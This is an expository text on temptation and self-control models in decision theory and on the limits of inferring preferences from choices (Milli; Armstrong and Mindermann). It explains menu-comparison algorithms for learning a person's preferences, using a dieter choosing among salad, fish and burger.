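The limit breaks the continuity axiom. A dish slightly less tempting than the salad does no harm, but if a small change to the recipe makes it slightly more tempting than the salad, the dieter eats it and the value of the menu suddenly drops. Gul and Pesendorfer show that a weaker continuity axiom, together with the other three, allows both kinds of person. But an observer can't compare the size of t with the size of c for someone who never resists, because doubling every t would change nothing.

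The two models also differ on whether removing a temptation helps. In Strotz's model the person's preferences change, so taking away the burger pleases them in the morning but frustrates them in the evening. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model their preferences stay the same, and they are better off without the burger.

Menu rankings do not always show which model fits. The ranking {salad} ≻ {salad, fish} ≻ {fish} could come from a dieter who resists the fish but loses some utility by doing so. Dean gives another explanation. Suppose a dieter never resists temptation but does not know what will tempt them, and thinks there is an even chance that they will want the fish. They value {salad, fish} at ½ · 4 + ½ · 2 = 3, just as the dieter with self-control does.

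Dekel and Lipman (2012) proved in *Costly Self‐Control and Random Self‐Indulgence* that any menu preference that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model also fits a version of Strotz's model in which the person is uncertain about what will tempt them. In the example, suppose the dieter at the table takes whatever maximises t + w · c, where w is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. They take the salad over the fish when 4w exceeds 1 + 2w, which happens half the time, and they always take the burger if it is there. All seven menus have the same values as before.

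The same construction works for any c and t. As w rises, the maximum of t + w · c grows at a rate equal to the c of the item the person takes. Averaging that c over all values of w therefore gives max (c + t) − max t, which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

So no set of menu comparisons, however large, can prove that someone resists temptation at a cost. An observer needs to see both menu choices and meals to tell the two dieters apart. From {salad, fish}, the dieter with self-control always eats the salad, while the other eats the fish half the time. The difference matters in practice because only the second dieter needs help with what they eat.

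### More than one temptation

Set betweenness assumes that only the most tempting item matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that it could fail if temptations add up or strike at random. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a dieter who wants to eat broccoli but may crave either salt or sugar, with equal probability:

| Food | c | t when craving salt | t when craving sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
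| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chips | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If the menu is {broccoli, cake}, the dieter eats the broccoli and gets 3 when they crave salt, but eats the cake and gets 0 when they crave sugar. The menu is therefore worth 1.5, and so is {broccoli, chips}. If all three foods are available, the dieter gives in to either craving, so the menu is worth 0. Set betweenness rules this out because the two smaller menus are equally good, so their union would also have to be worth 1.5.

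The same ranking can arise without uncertainty. If the person has both cravings at once and their costs add up, eating the broccoli has a self-control cost of 4 when one snack is available and 8 when both are. The menus are then worth −1 and −5. Dekel and colleagues point out that, oddly, someone in this version who gives in and eats the cake still incurs a cost of 6 for not eating the chips.

In their other example, a dieter who cannot avoid having ice cream in the house may want frozen yogurt there too, as a less fattening compromise when tempted. Let c be 6 for broccoli, 4 for yogurt and 0 for ice cream, and let t be 0, 6 and 8 respectively. Half the time the dieter feels no temptation and eats the broccoli. The other half, the dieter's payoff follows Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The menu is worth ½ · 6 + ½ · (8 − 8) = 3 without yogurt and ½ · 6 + ½ · (10 − 8) = 4 with it.

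The original model cannot explain this if the dieter also prefers {broccoli, yogurt} to {yogurt}. In that model, such a preference means the dieter will always choose broccoli over yogurt, so adding yogurt to a menu with broccoli could only add to the temptation.

Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two other axioms. *Desire for commitment* requires every menu A to contain some item a such that {a} ≽ A. In other words, the person never values having a choice for its own sake. The other axiom, *approximate improvements are chosen*, starts from the idea that if adding an item b improves a menu, the person must sometimes choose b. They would then sometimes choose it from a smaller menu as well. So if A′ is any part of the original menu, and its best item a satisfies {a} ≻ {b}, then {a} ≻ A′∪{b}: the person strictly prefers committing to a. ("Approximate" extends the axiom to items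 that are arbitrarily close to ones that improve the menu.)

They keep order, continuity and independence, and add a technical condition that a finite number of items determines the value of each menu. The resulting formula is

U(A) = Σ qᵢ · max [c(x) − costᵢ(x, A)],

where qᵢ is the probability of situation i, and costᵢ adds up the self-control costs of all the temptations that strike in that situation. The commitment utility c is the same in every situation.

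Each half of set betweenness rules out a different complication. People whose preferences satisfy A ≽ A∪B whenever A ≽ B may face several temptations, but they know which will arise. People whose preferences satisfy both desire for commitment and A∪B ≽ B whenever A ≽ B face a single kind of temptation of uncertain strength.

This greater realism makes preferences harder to learn. The values of two-item menus no longer determine the values of larger ones. An observer who knew only that {broccoli, cake} and {broccoli, chips} were each worth 1.5 could not predict that all three together were worth 0. One-item menus still reveal c, but the observer can be sure of identifying the separate temptations only under an extra condition, roughly that c and the t's differ enough from one another.

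The assumption that c never varies also matters, because it excludes people who keep their options open because they are unsure what they will want, even on reflection. Dekel and colleagues show that if c can vary too, observers can no longer tell from menu rankings which values of c the person might have, or which temptations go with each value.

Their axioms also rule out some feelings about temptation. A dieter might prefer {yogurt, ice cream} to {yogurt} because choosing yogurt feels virtuous only when there is ice cream to refuse. This preference violates the desire-for-commitment axiom, since the dieter values having the choice more than either item alone.

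### When resisting gets harder

Dekel and colleagues kept independence and gave up set betweenness, while Noor and Takeoka kept set betweenness and gave up independence. Noor and Takeoka start from a dieter who skips dessert when the only alternative is a small piece of cake, but takes the small piece when a large one is also available. This cannot happen in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, because the dieter picks the item with the highest u, and an item's u does not depend on what else is on the menu.

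*Uphill Self-Control* explains the small piece of cake by making each additional unit of resistance harder than the last. The self-control cost becomes φ(max t(y) − t(x)), where φ is convex, meaning it rises ever more steeply.

For example, let the cost be the square of the gap in t. On the menu {salad, fish}, the dieter still eats the salad, which is worth 4 − 1² = 3. Adding a pie with c = 0 and t = 2 lowers the value of eating the salad to 4 − 2² = 0 and the fish to 2 − 1² = 1. Eating the pie is worth 0, so the dieter switches to fish. Under the original formula, the dieter would still eat the salad.

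Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, propose a different explanation, in which a very tempting item triggers a craving that weakens resistance to everything. The self-control cost is

ψ(max t(y)) · (max t(y) − t(x)),

where ψ increases with the strongest temptation on the menu. The dieter then maximises c + ψ · t. The salad beats the fish by 2 in c and loses by 1 in t, so they switch to the fish once ψ exceeds 2, even if they never touch the dish that caused the craving.

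Noor and Takeoka cite an experiment by John List as evidence that people behave like this. Participants with $10 could give up to $5 of it to someone who had $5, and on average they gave $1. When they could also take $1 from the other person, few did, but the average gift fell to $0. Noor and Takeoka suggest that the chance to take money made selfishness more tempting. It may instead have changed what participants thought they were expected to give. List did not ask participants which set of options they would have preferred to face, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

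The two versions make different predictions. Suppose two restaurants sometimes send the wrong dish, with the same probability whatever the dieter orders. One sends a burger by mistake and the other sends a salad. Every order is more tempting at the restaurant that sends burgers, by the same amount, so the gap in temptation between any two orders is the same at both. Self-control is therefore equally costly at both if its cost depends on that gap, but more costly at the restaurant that sends burgers if strong temptations weaken resistance.

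Both versions keep the order, continuity and set betweenness axioms but weaken independence. An observer can still identify c from one-item menus and lotteries, but can learn the shape of φ or ψ only over the range of temptations that the person sometimes resists.

A larger problem is that choices from one menu no longer predict choices from another. The Boltzmann formula assumes that the odds of choosing salad over fish are the same whatever else is on the menu, as does any method that gives each item a single consumption utility. If Noor and Takeoka are right, a system that has observed someone choose salad over fish a hundred times may still be wrong about what they will eat when pie is also on the menu.

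## Why consumption choices alone do not reveal menu preferences

Suppose that Gul and Pesendorfer's original formula is exactly right, and that an observer can predict every meal a person will eat. The observer still cannot tell which menus the person would choose. Milli proves this from three premises:

- The observer sees only consumption choices.
- Those choices depend only on u, the sum of c and t.
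- Nothing else restricts c and t.

In Milli's proof, the observer can offer a person any menu and record what the person chooses. By trying every menu, the observer can learn how the person ranks all the items by u. But adding an amount to an item's c and subtracting the same amount from its t leaves u unchanged, so the observer cannot tell from these choices how much of u is commitment utility and how much is temptation.

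To prove this, number the items from best to worst by commitment utility, so that x₁ is the one the person most wants on reflection. Now imagine a second person with

c′(xᵢ) = i and t′(xᵢ) = c(xᵢ) + t(xᵢ) − i.

Both people have the same u for every item, so they take the same item from every menu. But c′ increases down the list, so the second person ranks the items in exactly the opposite order on reflection. (Milli's printed proof has c′(xᵢ) = −i, a slip that keeps the original order.)

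The construction works for any other ranking too, because we can choose any c′ and set t′ = u − c′. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible rankings without ties, and the same consumption choices fit all of them.

### A dieter and their reversed twin

Here is the dieter from the previous section beside a "twin" with the opposite commitment ranking:

| Dish | Dieter's c | Dieter's t | Twin's c | Twin's t | u for both |
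|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The twin might be someone who needs to regain weight after an illness but has become used to light meals. From a menu of salad and burger, both eat the burger, but the dieter has given in to temptation while the twin has resisted it. From a menu of salad and fish, both eat the salad, but the dieter has resisted and the twin has given in.

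Although they eat the same meals, they value the menus differently:

| Menu | Both eat | Value to the dieter | Value to the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | Salad | 4 | 0 |
| {fish} | Fish | 2 | 2 |
| {burger} | Burger | 1 | 3 |
| {salad, fish} | Salad | 3 | 0 |
| {salad, burger} | Burger | 1 | 1 |
| {fish, burger} | Burger | 1 | 3 |
| {salad, fish, burger} | Burger | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that a food delivery service offers salad and burgers, and wants to help by hiding one dish. Hiding the burger makes the dieter better off by 3 and the twin worse off by 1. Hiding the salad does nothing for the dieter and makes the twin better off by 2. The service could not work out which dish to hide from a complete record of their meals, but it could learn more by asking whether they would rather have {salad} or {salad, burger}. The dieter prefers {salad} (4 versus 1), and the twin prefers {salad, burger}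 (1 versus 0).

Random variation in what people eat does not help an observer tell the dieter from the twin. If both follow the Boltzmann formula with utility u, they have the same probability of choosing each dish from each menu. The observer could infer from the frequencies how far apart the dishes are in u, but not why.

What a person eats does support one conclusion about menus. In this model, removing a dish they would not have eaten never makes them worse off, because it leaves the highest u unchanged and may reduce the highest t. This conclusion does not extend to the burger that causes the dieter's problem, because the dieter eats it.

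### Treating the person as untempted

An observer with only consumption data might ignore temptation and value each menu by the highest u of any option on it. Milli calls this ranking the *standardized preference*. Researchers can calculate it easily because they already have methods for learning u from choices.

For the dieter, it gives every menu with a burger the highest value, 5, although these are the worst menus. Of the 21 pairs of menus, it puts 12 in the wrong order and treats one more as a tie although the dieter prefers one menu to the other. It does better for the twin, with four pairs in the wrong order and four false ties.

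Milli proves that the standardized preference is correct in only two cases. In one, t is the same for every item, so all items are equally tempting. In the other, c equals t multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the person is most tempted by what they most want anyway. In both cases the person has no preference for commitment. But the standardized preference can be wrong even about someone with no preference for commitment, such as a person whose c is the same for every item but whose t varies. On reflection they don't care which item they get, so they are indifferent between all menus, but the standardized preference ranks the menus by how tempting they are.

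To see how the error grows, Milli simulated choices among ten items, drawing each item's c and t independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. She then mixed the two utilities to create a range of people, with

c_α = αc + (1 − α)t and t_α = αt + (1 − α)c.

At α = 0.5 the two mixtures are equal, so the standardized preference is exact. As α rises towards 1, the preference for commitment grows. Milli measures the error as the share of pairs of menus on which the true and standardized rankings disagree. This error increases with α, but she shows the increase only in a figure and does not report the values.

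For every α, c_α and t_α add up to c + t, so the simulated people all eat the same meals and have the same standardized preference. Only the true ranking changes, so an observer could not tell from the consumption data that the error was growing.

For single-item menus, we can calculate the expected error directly. The standardized preference puts no pairs in the wrong order at α = 0.5, about 15% at α = 0.75 and 25% at α = 1. These figures depend on Milli's assumption that c and t are unrelated. The error is larger if the more tempting items tend to be the ones people want less on reflection. With a correlation of −0.5 between c and t, for example, a third of pairs are in the wrong order at α = 1.

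### When the observer has no model of the person

Milli's observer knows that the person follows Gul and Pesendorfer's model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers an observer who does not know how the person makes decisions. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and weaknesses. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation and tries to infer the reward function and the planner.

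Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. For the dieter, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

- The dieter wants nothing, and eats what they eat for no reason.
- The dieter wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The dieter wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

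This problem is much worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer assumes a particular planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem by Magnac and Thesmar for the standard model. If the observer knows the planner and how actions affect what happens next, behaviour determines the reward function except for adjustments that depend only on the person's situation and don't affect their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result showing that observing the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment can leave only an arbitrary constant undetermined. But more environments do not help when the planner is unknown, just as more menus do not help Milli's observer.

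*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers assumptions of different strengths about someone who is still learning to act well. An observer who assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best available reward disappears over time can learn which action the person prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how the person ranks the other actions. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each situation. Neither assumption fits a dieter who keeps giving in to temptation.

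Preferring the simplest explanation that fits gives the observer little reason to reject the three absurd explanations of the dieter's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the three are almost as simple as any explanation that fits can be. Every such explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a program that does this needs only a few more lines to express any of the three.

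Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If every reward is negated and the planner reverses the signs before using them, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. For example, "maximises R" and "minimises −R" describe the same choices and are about equally short. Armstrong and Mindermann show that considering running time as well as length does not solve the problem.

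They also conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour would be much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and whether the effect is as large for wine. It would also have to answer questions about rationality on which people disagree. This conjecture is less convincing, because if people's behaviour really does come from something like goals and planning, the reasonable explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest one that fits. However, the result about opposite reward functions does not rely on it.

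As with the dieter's burgers, a good statistical fit is little evidence that a model has recovered a person's preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard maximum-entropy model, a version of Boltzmann rationality for sequences of actions, can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, even if the reward function it recovers is not the person's own.

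Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees everything the person does, which would include choosing menus. So even menu choices reveal preferences only if we assume something about how people choose menus. Behaviour alone can't rule out that someone who picks {salad} over {salad, burger} always picks the menu they like less. Milli's question distinguishes the dieter from the twin because she assumes that people choose menus without temptation and correctly foresee what they will do next.

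Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. An observer can sensibly make the same assumptions, but should not expect consumption data to confirm them.

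### Knowing what tempts people

Milli's result may matter little in practice, because we usually know something about temptation. Far more people struggle to resist burgers than salad. An observer who knows this will think the dieter much more likely than the twin.

Such prior knowledge may be enough to act on. Hiding the burger helps the dieter by 3 and harms the twin by 1, so it is better on average than doing nothing if the chance of facing a dieter is above a quarter. But watching the person eat can never improve the observer's starting estimate. If the observer begins with odds of 99 to 1 that the person is the dieter, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a thousand meals. Someone who does want to regain weight will therefore keep getting the wrong help. The initial odds must come from another source, such as what people say about their cravings or which menus they choose.

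Suppose the observer knows which dishes are more tempting, but not by how much. The observer can then learn from meals where the dieter resists temptation. If the dieter eats salad when the more tempting fish is available, the dieter must want the salad more on reflection. But if the dieter eats the burger, the most tempting dish, the observer can't tell whether the dieter wanted it on reflection. For example, another person might have c values of 4, 2.8 and 4.5 for salad, fish and burger, and t values of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. This person finds the dishes tempting in the same order as the dieter and eats the same meals, but wants the burger most on reflection.

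To tell these two apart, the observer needs to know the size of the temptation. The burger's u is 1 higher than the salad's, so the person wants the salad more on reflection only if the burger's t exceeds the salad's by more than 1. If the observer knows t exactly, in the same units as u, they can subtract it from u to get c. They can't get t from a craving rated seven out of ten, because nothing connects the rating scale to the units of u.

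The observer could instead start from situations where they already know what the person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game. Researchers can assume that the server values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and then use the server's choices to study the server's beliefs. Similarly, an observer who knew a dieter's c for some dishes could work out t from the dieter's meals, and then use it to predict how tempting similar dishes would be. This assumes that temptation works the same way in both cases. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried to learn a model of behaviour and a reward function in two separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties.

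Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how people reach their decisions. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, we could tell which goal she had. If Alice is human, though, we would first have to know what the relevant activity in her brain represented, which is also a hard problem.

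### Changing the strength of temptation

Consumption choices become more informative if temptation varies in strength while c stays the same. Suppose that a snack before dinner halves every t. The dieter now values the salad at 4, the fish at 2.5 and the burger at 3, so they switch from the burger to the salad. The twin values them at 2, 2.5 and 4, so they still eat the burger.

Suppose someone chooses the salad when temptation is weak and the burger when it is strong. Strengthening temptation can only cause this switch if the burger is more tempting. Since they chose the salad under weak temptation even though the burger was more tempting, they must want the salad more on reflection. The observer doesn't need to know how much temptation changed, only that it became stronger and that c, how much the person wants each meal on reflection, did not change. Using a snack before the meal to weaken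 temptation may fail this condition, because a person who is less hungry may have good reason to want a lighter meal.

The menu might change how strong temptation is, as it does for Noor and Takeoka's dieter, who takes a small piece of cake only when a large one is also available. Under either of their explanations, the switch shows that, on reflection, the dieter would rather skip dessert. Milli's result does not apply to such people, because their choices depend on more than c + t.

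The person may take the small piece because it looks modest beside the large one, without finding it any harder to resist. An observer would need other reasons to think that temptation caused the switch. Noor (2011), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, sets these cases aside and assumes that a person's choice between two items does not depend on what else is available.

### Choosing from a distance

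Noor uses people's choices between things they will receive later. He assumes that temptation has less influence as the delay grows, so that choices get closer to the person's view of what they should do. He calls this view their *normative preference* and defines it as the ranking that their choices approach as the delay increases without limit. He proves that, in his model, the person's normative utility gives this same ranking.

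As a simplified example, suppose that each day of delay halves the weight of t compared with c. The dieter and the twin order a dish for delivery today, tomorrow or in two days, and rank the dishes from best to worst:

| Delivery | Dieter's ranking | Twin's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Burger, salad, fish | Burger, salad, fish |
| Tomorrow | Salad, burger, fish | Burger, fish, salad |
| In two days | Salad, fish, burger | Burger, fish, salad |

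Orders for today are ordinary consumption choices and don't distinguish between the two people. Orders for tomorrow do, but they wrongly suggest that the dieter prefers a burger to fish. By two days ahead, both rankings match c. An advance order for a single dish amounts to a choice between one-item menus, so the observer is no longer relying on second-stage choices alone.

Noor also looks at distant choices because menus themselves may be tempting. Someone choosing a restaurant for a meal in a few minutes may find {salad, burger} hard to turn down because it offers a burger. If they do not choose {salad}, an observer who relies on Gul and Pesendorfer's test will wrongly conclude that the burger does not tempt them, or even that they want it more than the salad. Noor also objected, in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, that the test may be impossible to carry out, since it requires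 observing people when they are not tempted.

Longer delays reduce this problem but create others. Noor notes that there may be no delay long enough to give the right ranking for every pair of menus. His method also assumes that the person does not expect their tastes to change. A dieter who expects to reach their target weight by next year may order a burger for then, although they do not think they should eat one now.

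## Learning menu preferences by comparing menus

Milli asks people to compare whole menus, rather than choose single dishes well in advance as in Noor's method. In a *menu comparison*, the observer shows a person two menus before temptation sets in and asks which one they would rather choose from later. The person picks one or says they are indifferent.

Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus and fifty make more than a million billion, so learning a full menu preference by comparing every menu would be impractical. Milli's algorithm needs far fewer questions because it assumes Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, in which a menu's value is the highest u of any dish on it minus the highest t. It also assumes that no two dishes have the same c, t or u.

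### Two questions about a pair of dishes

For two dishes, x and y, the observer asks the person to compare {x} with {x, y}, and then {y} with {x, y}. The observer can tell from the answers which dish has the higher u and which has the higher t.

Suppose that x has the higher u and y has the higher t. Taking y off {x, y} removes the stronger temptation and the person still eats x, so they prefer {x}. Taking x off leaves the stronger temptation in place and removes the dish they would have eaten, so {y} is worse than {x, y}. If x has both the higher u and the higher t, adding y to {x} changes neither maximum, and the person is indifferent between {x} and {x, y}. The same reasoning gives six possible cases:

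| Higher c | Higher u | Higher t | Ranking of menus | From {x, y}, the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | x | {x} ~ {x, y} ≻ {y} | eats x, untempted by y |
| y | x | x | {y} ≻ {x, y} ~ {x} | gives in to x |
| x | y | y | {x} ≻ {x, y} ~ {y} | gives in to y |
| y | y | y | {y} ~ {x, y} ≻ {x} | eats y, untempted by x |
| x | x | y | {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | eats x, resisting y |
| y | y | x | {y} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {x} | eats y, resisting x |

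There are six cases instead of eight because c = u − t, so a dish with the higher u and the lower t must also have the higher c.

Two questions with three possible answers each allow nine combinations, and the table covers six of them. The model rules out the other three: being indifferent both times, preferring each dish alone to a menu with both, and preferring a menu with both to each dish alone. An observer who gets one of these combinations knows that the answers don't fit the model. For example, someone who prefers {x, y} to both {x} and {y} may want to keep their options open, a case that Milli's procedure does not cover.

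Records of meals cannot reveal c by themselves, but they can halve the number of questions. If the observer knows that the person eats x when offered both dishes, then x has the higher u, and the observer only needs to ask how the person ranks {x} and {x, y}. If the person is indifferent, x also has the higher t, and if the person prefers {x}, y has the higher t.

### From pairs of dishes to all menus

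The full algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the dishes by u and by t, asking the two questions above whenever the sorting method needs to compare two dishes.
2. Put menus in the same group if they have the same top dish by u and the same top dish by t. The person is indifferent between all the menus in a group, so this step needs no questions.
3. Sort the groups by asking the person to compare one menu from each.

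For the dieter from the earlier sections, the first step gives these results:

| Pair | Answers | Higher u | Higher t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and fish | {salad} ≻ {salad, fish} ≻ {fish} | Salad | Fish |
| Salad and burger | {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ~ {burger} | Burger | Burger |
| Fish and burger | {fish} ≻ {fish, burger} ~ {burger} | Burger | Burger |

The order by u is burger, salad, fish, and the order by t is burger, fish, salad. The burger comes first in both orders, so the four menus that include it form one group, and the seven menus form only four groups. In this case the six answers are also enough to rank the groups, so the observer can skip the third step. The dieter likes {salad} best, then {salad, fish}, then {fish}, and then every menu with the burger.

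There is one group for each dish, plus one for each pair of dishes where the person would resist one to eat the other. The dieter has three dishes and resists in one pair, which makes four groups. With n dishes, the number of groups ranges from n, if the person never resists temptation, to n(n+1)/2, if they resist in every pair.

The next table shows the most questions that the observer could need with merge sort, a standard sorting method:

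| Dishes | Menus | Most groups | To sort the dishes | To sort the groups | To sort all menus directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 | 90 | 267 | 9,207 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 210 | 276 | 1,425 | 20 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1,275 | 948 | 11,978 | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Sorting the n dishes takes O(n log n) questions, meaning that the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n log n. Sorting the groups takes O(n² log n) questions, and sorting all the menus directly would take O(n · 2ⁿ).

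The observer can rank some groups without asking. One menu must be better than another if its top dish by u is at least as good, its most tempting dish is no more tempting, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. Milli states this rule with one inequality reversed. She gives rank 1 to the most tempting dish, so a better menu needs a lower rank number for u and a *higher* one for t, but she says it has lower numbers in both. By her version, the burger, which ranks first in both orders, would make the dieter's best menu. The error does not affect the algorithm, which finds the order of the groups by asking.

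Sorting the groups is a version of a well-known computer science problem, which is to sort all the sums formed by taking one number from each of two lists of n numbers. Here the lists are the u's and the negatives of the t's. There are up to n² sums, but they depend on only 2n numbers, so most ways of ordering them are impossible. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that O(n²) comparisons are therefore enough, which would save a factor of log n. However, choosing those comparisons may take a lot of computing time.

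*Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) showed that comparisons involving several sums at once reduce the number of comparisons needed from the order of n² to the order of n, apart from logarithmic factors. An observer could phrase one of these comparisons as a choice between coin tosses. If a person would rather have an even chance of menus A and D than an even chance of B and C, then the person prefers A to B by more than C to D. Such questions are harder to answer than ordinary menu comparisons, so a shorter survey would not necessarily be easier.

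### Approximate rankings

People won't answer 12,000 questions about what they want for dinner, so Milli's second algorithm asks fewer questions and accepts some errors. It keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results and decides based on whether the total is positive.

To use one, the observer describes each menu by 2n zeros and ones. The first n places show which position in the order by u the menu's top dish holds, and the other n places do the same for t. For example, the top dish on {salad, fish} by u is the salad, which is second in that order, and the top dish by t is the fish, also second. The menu becomes

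(0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0).

The correct weights are the dishes' u's in order, followed by their t's in order with minus signs. For the dieter these are

(5, 4, 3, −4, −1, 0),

which values {salad, fish} at 4 − 1 = 3, as before. (Milli's printed formulas omit the minus signs and put both ones in the first half of the list, but the method needs both corrections.)

The observer does not know the weights, but each answer narrows them down. If the person prefers menu A to menu B, the weights must give A the higher total. The observer asks about randomly drawn pairs of menus, then uses linear programming to find weights that agree with every answer. These weights predict the answers to all the other questions.

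Milli shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted ranking gets no more than a share ε of all pairs of menus wrong, provided that the observer asks about

O((n + log(1/δ)) / ε)

random pairs, in addition to the O(n log n) questions for the first step. (The usual version of this bound has an extra factor of log(1/ε).) For a fixed error rate, the total therefore grows as n log n instead of n² log n. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of random pairs.

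This guarantee is limited because it counts every pair of menus equally, and almost all menus are large. With 20 dishes, a menu drawn at random has ten dishes on average. Only 210 of the 1,048,575 menus have one or two dishes, so about 0.04% of pairs include such a menu. A ranking that is right about 99.9% of pairs could therefore be wrong about every pair that includes one of these small menus, which are the ones people ask for when they want to commit themselves.

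Random menus also rarely leave out the strongest temptations. Half of all menus include the most tempting dish, and only about one in a thousand leaves out all ten of the most tempting dishes. The answers therefore provide a lot of information about how the person ranks menus full of temptations, but very little about the menus that someone avoiding temptation would want.

This is fairly simple to fix, because the result that Milli uses holds for any way of drawing the pairs, as long as the error is measured on pairs drawn the same way. An observer could draw from the menus that a system might offer, or take one small menu from each group. The answers from the first step, which all concern menus of one or two dishes, can also help narrow down the weights.

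### When single dishes are enough

An observer who only wants to know c only needs to sort the one-item menus, because a one-item menu is worth exactly the c of its item. Sorting takes O(n log n) questions, and for 50 dishes merge sort needs at most 237. The observer can ask, for example, "If you could have only one of these tomorrow evening, which would it be?"

This approach also needs fewer assumptions. People do not have to predict how they will behave at the table, because there will be nothing to choose, and temptation does not have to follow Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. They only have to be free of temptation when they answer and believe that they will have no other choice later.

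In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a menu is worth the c of the dish the person will eat, minus any self-control cost. No menu can therefore be better than one containing only the dish with the highest c, so a system that could offer a single option would need to know only c to choose the best menu.

Most systems have to offer more than one option, and choosing the options by c can then produce the wrong menu. Suppose a delivery service must list at least two dishes and can add either fish or pasta to the dieter's salad. The pasta has a c of 2.5 and a t of 3, while the fish has a c of 2 and a t of 1. If the service chose by c, it would add the pasta. The dieter would give in and eat it, so the menu would be worth 2.5. With the fish, the dieter would resist and eat the salad, and the menu would be worth 3. Ranking menus gives the right answer here, as it does when the salad is sold out or when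 a person will accept only some restrictions.

Even then, the service may not need the whole ranking. To choose between two menus, it can ask about just those two. It can also settle some cases using the orders by u and t, which take only O(n log n) questions to learn. If the most tempting dish on a menu is not the one with the highest u, removing it makes the person better off, because they would have eaten something else anyway. But if the same dish is at the top of both orders, as the burger is, the service has to ask.

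A ranking does not show how much better one menu is than another. If the dieter shares a kitchen with the twin who needs to gain weight, a household robot can't learn from the ranking whether hiding the burger would help one of them more than it would harm the other. To learn that, the observer would need to ask questions about lotteries and have some way to compare the two people's utilities.

### Mistaken answers

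Milli proves that the algorithms work when people always answer correctly, but she does not test them on real people. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 90 answers about ten dishes are right is 1%. Asking each question five times and using the majority answer raises this to about 90%, but takes 450 questions. Repetition also helps only if the errors are independent, and people who misunderstood a question or remember their last answer will probably make the same mistake again.

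Reports of indifference are a particular problem because four of the six cases depend on them. If the dieter doesn't notice the small effort of resisting fish, they will report indifference between {salad} and {salad, fish}. The observer will then conclude that the salad is more tempting than the fish and that a system can add fish to the menu without doing harm.

Milli writes in a footnote that her results still hold if the answers show only that one menu is at least as good as the other. This is true if the observer can ask the question in both directions and an indifferent person says yes both times, but not if people have to pick one menu and choose arbitrarily when they are indifferent. Someone who gives in to burgers and someone who resists them will both pick {salad} over {salad, burger}, and both may pick {salad, burger} over {burger}, in which case the observer can't tell from their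 answers which of them would eat the burger.

People seem willing to express indifference when they can. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants could choose more than one option from a menu of gift-card pairs. When a menu had two options, participants chose both 16% of the time, and 71% of participants chose everything on a menu at least once. However, someone may choose both options because they can't compare them rather than because they find them equally good.

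A more realistic approach might apply the Boltzmann formula to menus, so that people choose the better menu more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With k = 1 and a self-control cost of 1, the dieter would choose {salad} over {salad, fish} 73% of the time. The observer could then use the choice frequencies to estimate how large the differences are, which is impossible with error-free answers. But the observer could never confirm exact indifference, and small self-control costs would be very hard to detect. At a rate of 73%, about 20 answers would give the observer roughly a 50% chance of ruling out an even split with 95% confidence. With a self-control cost of 0.1, the rate would fall to 52.5%, and the observer would need about 1,500 answers for the same chance.

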